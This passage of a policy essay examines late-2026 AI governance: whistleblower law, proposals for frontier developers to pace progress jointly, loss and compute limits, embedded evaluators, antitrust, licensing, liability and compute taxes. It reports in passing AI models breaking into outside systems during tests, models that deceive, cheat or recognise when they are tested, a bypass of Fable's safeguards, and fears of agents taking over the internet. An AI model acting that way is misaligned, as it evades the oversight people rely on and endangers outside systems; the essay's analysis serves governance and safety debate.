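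None of the American rules would clearly have covered Jacob Coxon's resignation post or the open letters about military work. Employees who go public mostly protect themselves by leaving first, revealing nothing confidential, or hiding their names.

### Leaks and false alarms

Companies have legitimate secrets. A report about weak safeguards might explain how to get past them, and a rival would pay well for the details of a training method. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, separates such trade secrets from the much larger body of information that companies merely keep private. He puts internal discussions and many facts about safety systems in the second group. An engineer could disclose that managers cancelled a test without helping anyone copy the model.

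Sending dangerous details to an official is safer than publishing them. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Federal law also gives people immunity for confidentially revealing a trade secret to the government, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it would not protect an engineer who reports conduct they know is legal.

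This is a good reason to make employees try officials first, but a weaker one for never protecting those who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Europe's rules are similar. Companies may reply that a frightened employee will see emergencies where there are none, and that a journalist can't take back a published story. But a court would have to decide, possibly years later, whether the employee's fear was reasonable, so careful employees would probably use the exception rarely.

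The engineer may also be wrong. Perhaps the company replaced the test with a faster automated one and told only the safety team. The laws protect anyone whose belief was reasonable, even if it was mistaken, because employees who had to be right would report only what they could already prove. A person who made the story up would have no protection. A confidential false alarm takes some of the investigators' time and requires some explanation from the company, but it need not damage the company's reputation.

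### When nobody acts on a report

A whistleblower law can stop a company from punishing the engineer, but it can't make a regulator do anything about the test. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General may forward an employee's report to lawmakers or other agencies, but does not have to. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the developer didn't commit to the test in its framework, the Attorney General may have no grounds to sue. The Attorney General's first annual summary of employees' reports is due in January 2027.

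European authorities must tell the person who made a report what they are doing about it, normally within three months. A company that skipped a test to meet a launch date will probably have released the model long before then.

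## Proposals for developers to slow down together

A regulator that takes three months to answer a report can't keep up with companies that release a new model every couple of months. As a more direct remedy, several people who run or work for frontier developers proposed in 2026 that the developers slow down together.

### From a pause option to a speed limit

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Fortune (2026), they reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, but Favaro and Clark thought the trend led towards recursive self-improvement. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.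 *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic expected to use that option itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidential papers for its share offering days earlier. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), saw the old campaign for a pause returning with apparently more rational arguments but the same underlying fear. A company that wanted publicity might well have chosen that week, though it is odd for a company to tell prospective shareholders that it may stop developing its main product unless it expects that the condition for stopping will never be met.

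In late July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,000 had signed it within days. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They asked for the means to slow down but left open whether, when and how much to do so, so people who disagreed on these questions could sign the same letter.

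That summer, AI models at several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests, which made the question much more urgent. In mid-September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He also worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer because it was helping to build its successors.

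In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training their strongest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company stopped. Felstead blames the lack of any assurance that others would follow. Amodei's explanation is that the time would have been wasted, because studying 2023 models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, because current models can deceive and cheat. If he is right, a delay now would meet the main condition for delay to help in Gan's model, which is that safety knowledge builds up while developers wait.

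His plan had three steps, which companies could take in any order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

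Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want the head of the leading company to decide how the industry restrains itself.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of protection, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. The title of webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's force fairly well. The accord is voluntary, and Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* confirms that it creates no legally binding rules,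 so a signatory that breaks its word faces no penalty under it. The accord also doesn't require signatories to slow down, and in Gan's model, audits without a speed limit made developers hurry more. Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to turn the promises into law.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although his company, Anthropic, had asked in June for the option of a temporary pause. Perhaps he means only that a pause is a bad plan but worth keeping in reserve. Mowshowitz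 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the proposals but thinks Amodei must believe careful work can make the risk acceptably small, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

### The parts of an agreement

Anthropic's June essay says little about how a pause would work, but it lists what a pause would have to specify: "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". In slightly more detail, a pacing agreement needs five parts.

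| Part | Question it answers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | How far has each developer got? | OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures, on different scales |
| Limit | At what point must a developer stop? | No agreed figure |
| Condition | What must it achieve before going on? | A general aim, with no agreed test |
| Checker | Who confirms that it stopped? | Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has chosen some |
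| Penalty | What does a cheat lose? | Nothing agreed |

Felstead describes a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work when they meet safety thresholds they set beforehand.

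A good measure and a trusted checker could be enough without the penalty if the developers are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. He admitted that publishing OpenAI's own figures gives competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

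OpenAI reports loss as the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and are converted assuming, as is usual, that the logarithms are natural.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
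| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman hoped the whole field would agree to such limits and called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki can say where the breakthroughs in mathematics came only because they have already happened, so it is very hard to choose a limit in advance.

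The figures also suggest that there is little time to choose one. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A developer would need less than five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

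The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied all its accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration is one company catching up. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. 机器之心 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that loss also dropped sharply in a model Anthropic built in November and hasn't released. That is only one model, but OpenAI's past troubles can't explain the drop.

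### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer published that curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger.

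oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures behind the first objection. The last column is a general index of capability that Anthropic uses.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Loss also tracked capability poorly in Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These examples don't refute Pachocki's proposal, which allows for measurements besides loss, but they show that it would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

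*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another problem that Anthropic raised. Developers waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. When the limit lifted, they might jump so far ahead that the wait would only have postponed and concentrated the danger.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are much less precise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the skills models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which makes it harder to base a limit on them. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

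METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how hard this would be in practice. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly double the earlier speed, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. If a limit like this decided whether a company had to stop, the two sides could argue in good faith for months while the models kept improving.

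For now, nobody can compare the losses of the two companies' models, because each company tests its models on its own code. Only the slopes of the loss curves can be usefully compared. Developers could fix this fairly cheaply by having an outside body keep a secret test set and run every company's models on it, though they would also have to adjust for differences in how models divide up text.

### Limiting chips instead

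Another option is to measure what developers put into research instead of what comes out. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work, sort it into capability research and everything else, and publish the shares every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. In their illustration, pacing cuts the share of a developer's computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and raises the share that serves customers from about a fifth to 51%.

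This counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it avoids Kaplan's main objection. It also avoids a weakness of rules that apply only to very large training runs, which can miss frontier models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above that figure would have missed these models.

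But a cap set as a share of computing power allows more as the total grows. If a developer's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then after about ten months 20% of it would equal 66% of the original amount. The rule would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the absolute amount.

Capability research is also hard to define. Work that makes a model easier to monitor may also make it more useful. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than letting a company relabel a dangerous one. They point out that treating all of a company's work as capability research would be simplest but would leave no spare computing power for safety.

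Dean and Larsen admit that determined cheating would defeat the basic version of their scheme. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6%. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California already requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. Developers would then face a penalty for lying about their pace, but not for going too fast.

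### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. But the company can require the evaluators to remove certain sensitive material. It had already redacted parts of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the kind of information a pacing agreement would need most.

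Outside testers used to see models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the summer's best-known break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo stands to gain from this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and OpenAI later chose it as one. The argument still seems right, and an agreement about the speed of development can't rely on testers who arrive only when development is over.

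Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money, but part of its revenue comes from helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason not to find a popular model unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

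The evaluators in Amodei's plan check whether a company is keeping its commitments, report incidents, and assess its models and training. They cannot stop a training run, and Anthropic still has no common limit for them to enforce. They would be far more useful once a common limit existed.

### Could developers lawfully agree?

American antitrust law may forbid the agreement that would work best, a promise by rivals not to develop or release better models. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason. Felstead fears that the promise could fall into this second group.

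Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, safety might not count as one. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Courts might treat frontier AI differently, because the harm might be catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product. But a company that lost would owe three times the damages, and a friendly administration in Washington couldn't protect it from lawsuits by state attorneys general or private parties.

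The legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make developers trust an agreement, but they would also be good evidence in court that the developers made one.

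Kaplan says companies could adopt the loss limits individually, which may be legally safer. It is also weaker, because each company could then drop its limit on its own, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Governments could remove much of this antitrust obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect joint safety work. The guidance could explain when a court should weigh a pause's benefits. Congress could do more by requiring developers to stop at a specified level of capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead thinks this would be the cleanest solution and the least likely to come soon. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which they could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

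### Secret work and developers who stay out

A company could sign an agreement and keep developing in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the temptation to do so grows with the time between developing a capability and revealing it. Anthropic's curve shows how large that gap can be, since it ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Including them made the company's progress easier to see. But Anthropic chose what to publish, and a company that meant to cheat would leave out its best model.

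Embedded evaluators could compare a published curve with the training records, but they would have more trouble checking work done elsewhere. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about companies that use outside computing power or misclassify their research, which can happen without anyone planning to deceive. They also expect a chief executive who must sign the disclosure to check it more carefully.

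Another problem is that some developers may never join, such as Chinese companies and anyone who builds on an open-weight model, which its makers can't recall once people have downloaded it. Amodei believes that American companies can pace themselves without losing the country's lead. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy or steal.

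Suppose the leading companies agree to halve their speed, and the companies outside the agreement are eight months behind. If the outsiders continue at full speed, they catch up after 16 months. In that time the leaders make the progress they would otherwise have made in eight months, so they gain eight months. If the outsiders slow to three quarters speed because there is less to copy, they need 32 months to catch up, and the leaders gain 16 months. That is within the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make such a difference.

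An agreement among American companies could be useful even if China never joined, but probably not for long. Its usefulness would also depend on the size of their lead, which nobody knows exactly, and on how much developers outside the agreement copy from those inside it. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. He praised the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting incidents, though a hotline provides much less assurance than inspections would.

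### Who would profit

Agreements to slow down can make companies richer. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, pacing frees enough chips to more than double the share that serves customers. A developer could spend less on research and sell more of what it already has, while every serious rival did the same. This helps explain why executives with large computing bills find the idea attractive, and it gives antitrust officials good reason to be suspicious. But a rule is also more likely to last if it doesn't ruin the companies that follow it.

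Different limits favour different companies. A common ceiling on capability hurts the leader most, because it stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. A limit on the rate of progress suits the leader, because it keeps everyone in the same order. A cap on the share of chips used for research favours the company with the most chips. OpenAI recommends loss as the measure and Anthropic recommends a broader set of measures, and each may be recommending the rule that suits it best. The published figures don't show whether this is true, because the companies' losses aren't comparable and neither company has proposed a number.

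Any of these rules could hurt newcomers if the limits applied to them from the start. An agreement that covers only models near the frontier would spare most start-ups, but it could still protect the leading companies from the few challengers with enough money to join them.

### The price of waiting

Delay also harms the people whom better AI would have helped. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Pacing would make medical researchers wait longer for better models, though they would keep the ones they already use and might get more access to them if developers shifted chips from AI research to customers.

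The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will die without a radical advance in medicine, so he concludes that they should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence sooner.

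About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would, by a rough calculation, lose as many lives on average as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. A two-year delay would then be worth it only if it reduced the risk by more than 1.5 points, say from 10% to below 8.5%. If superintelligence could prevent only a fifth of deaths at first, the same delay would need to reduce the risk by more than 0.3 points.

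If the risk is anywhere near 10%, a delay of a year or two that greatly reduced it, as Amodei hopes, would pass either test. For someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, no delay could pass even the easier one. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. Counting them would shift the result enormously in favour of waiting, because extinction would prevent all of their lives and a short delay would prevent hardly any.

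His conclusion still allows for some pacing. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers learn most from each month of work when they have the real system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It would be a mistake to keep waiting once another year of research no longer reduced the risk enough to justify the delay, so developers would need to know what they were waiting for. Pachocki's proposal makes each limit depend on progress in understanding and monitoring AI, but until developers agree on a test of that progress, they could lift a limit as soon as waiting became expensive.

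## Government rules that would change the incentives

A company that has agreed to wait can change its mind once waiting becomes expensive. A legal limit is much harder to back out of, and it can also bind a rival that never agreed to wait. Most rules that governments have passed or considered are milder than a limit on speed. They change what a developer gains by hurrying, what it loses after an accident, or how many rivals it has.

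### Disclosure

A developer gains less from skipping a precaution if customers, investors and officials can find out. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, since customers would never see those models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois.

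The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, and it can order a model off the market. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

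SB 53 also has a gap that its drafters may not have expected. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took fewer. A company might therefore release one of the world's most capable models without having to report on it to California. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can add models that fall below it. California officials must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can change it.

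The main weakness of disclosure rules is that they set no safety standard. A company can publish an undemanding safety framework, follow it faithfully and still race its competitors. Better information helps only if someone acts on it, and a customer who likes a model has little reason to drop it over a risk to strangers.

Congress may also take some of this power away from the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not yet published the text. California's governor, by contrast,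 ordered officials in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026).

### Permission before release

If every developer has to pass the same tests, none can reach customers sooner by skipping them. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms may both release early even though each would earn more if both waited for their test results. A compulsory test would give them the better outcome without requiring either to trust the other.

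In June 2026, Amodei proposed rules based on those for aviation. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Its power would cover only those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

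Private testers might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Aviation had a similar failure when the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The inspections of testers that Amodei proposes are meant to prevent such leniency, but officials would need to understand the tests about as well as the testers do.

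A test before release also comes late. Automated AI research is one of the four dangers on Amodei's list, and a developer can do all of it with a model it never releases. Requiring the test at the start of internal use would help, but it would make the rule considerably more intrusive.

Amodei complains in the same essay that drugs take seven to eight years to get through regulators, who often expect them to fail. An AI regulator that was nearly that slow would in effect impose a pause, even if Congress had not intended one, but a regulator that always finished within a few weeks might miss dangers that take months to find. Amodei has published his proposal as draft legislation, but Congress has not passed it.

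The United States has a voluntary system instead. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorising it. On the same site, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*) wrote that the order had most of the parts of a workable system but should have made it compulsory.

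The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The framework leaves out open models and was not designed for Chinese developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, wanted to build on this practice and warned that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations.

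### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, a government directive barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers for reasons of national security. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone.

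Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific reason, but that it understood someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But it also conceded that no developer could make safeguards that were impossible to bypass, so a government that required such safeguards of everyone could recall almost any model.

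The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

OpenAI changed its plans before the ban ended. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of to everyone. The government cleared a general release around 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary framework into a compulsory one. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It objects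 to a secret power without clear limits. For example, the White House could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold. This affects incentives as well as fairness. Suppose a recall costs a developer $500 million and an extra month of testing costs $50 million. If the government recalls 20% of models that skipped the extra tests and 2% of those that had them, testing reduces average recall costs by $90 million, so it is worth doing. If the government recalls 11% of both, testing saves nothing, and the developer has more reason to spend the $50 million on lobbying instead.

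The episode did show that the government can stop a release within hours and that a leading developer will obey. A statute could keep that power and require officials to publish their reasons and defend them quickly in court. The Constitution may also require quick review. American courts have long required officials who license speech to decide promptly and let a judge review their refusals. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, count as speech, but he would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

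### Paying for harm

Testing rules depend on officials knowing what to look for. Liability rules leave more of that judgment to the developer, which knows its model best and pays if it was wrong. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

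Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn a developer $30 million but add a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $50 million, so it would wait. If it were liable only for negligence, and victims could prove negligence only half the time, it would expect to pay $25 million and would release the model early.

New European product liability rules are due to apply to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective model will not have to prove that its maker was careless. They will still have to show that the model was defective, and only people can claim, not organisations. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, injured patients might have a case under these rules, but the hospital would not.

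Liability stops working for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Once a disaster is large enough to ruin the company, the threat of damages gives it no reason to prevent an even larger one. This limit matters because, in Gan's model, the risk more than halved when each developer had to account for all the danger its research added.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts get round this by adding punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 accidents of a certain kind cause $100 million of harm each and the other one causes $10 trillion, of which the developer could pay only $1 trillion. The unpaid $9 trillion averages $9 billion per accident, so a court would add roughly that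 much to each award for a small accident. The developer would then face the full expected cost while it was still able to pay.

There are two serious difficulties with the added sum. It is 90 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A court would also have to decide that the chance of catastrophe was one in 1,000 rather than one in 100,000, and trial evidence is unlikely to settle that.

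Compulsory insurance also makes the developer pay before a disaster. An insurer can charge a careless company more each year, or refuse to cover it at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a requirement that covers catastrophic rather than routine accidents, encourages a specialist insurer or a mutual, and does not let a developer insure itself. The insured companies own a mutual together, so each has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, since one company's accident would cost them all.

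The United States requires owners of large nuclear reactors to insure against accidents. Each reactor's owner must buy $500 million of cover, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all the owners contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability to that amount. The public would therefore bear any losses above it, even though the industry has decades of accident records. AI insurers would have almost no records from which to set a price. None of the Californian, New York or European laws on frontier AI requires developers to insure against catastrophe.

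### The price of computing power

A tax on computing power, or compute, would make it more expensive to develop AI quickly, but it would also make safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager compared these effects in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). Each developer in their model divides its spending between performance, which helps it beat its rivals, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the developers are evenly matched, raising the price of compute makes disaster less likely only if performance grows faster than safety as developers buy more compute.

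Suppose that doubling compute makes models 60% more capable but improves safety by only 30%. Cheap chips then add to the danger, and taxing them helps. If the figures are reversed, a tax does harm and a subsidy would be better. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. The answer could also change if AI systems take over safety research, because that research would then need far more chips than it does now.

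They find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, presumably because the developer gets far enough ahead to take more care. Subsidising a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps too, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes disaster more likely. A plausible reason is that it spends part of the money on performance, and its rivals cut back on safety to keep up. Anthropic may be more careful than OpenAI, but subsidising it would be a good use of public money only if it were much more careful.

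A tax would also have to be very large to slow anyone down. In Gan's scenario, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% of what a developer stands to gain. If Anthropic's value on its first day of trading is a rough guide to that gain, a month is worth about $48 billion. A 20% tax on the $70 billion that Anthropic must spend within a year would cost it $14 billion. The comparison is loose because Gan's figure is an assumption about how strong the competition is, but a modest tax would probably do more to raise revenue than to slow developers down.

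No major government taxes compute to slow AI down. The nearest American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. This would make computing power scarcer and more expensive, somewhat as a tax would, but the extra money would go to the owners of existing data centres rather than the government. In June Sanders also proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, to pay for a public wealth fund. Unless companies expected more such taxes later, this would share out the gains without changing their incentive to hurry, because they would owe the same amount whether they hurried or not.

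### Power to stop

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offered them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical means to cut off users and shut the system down.

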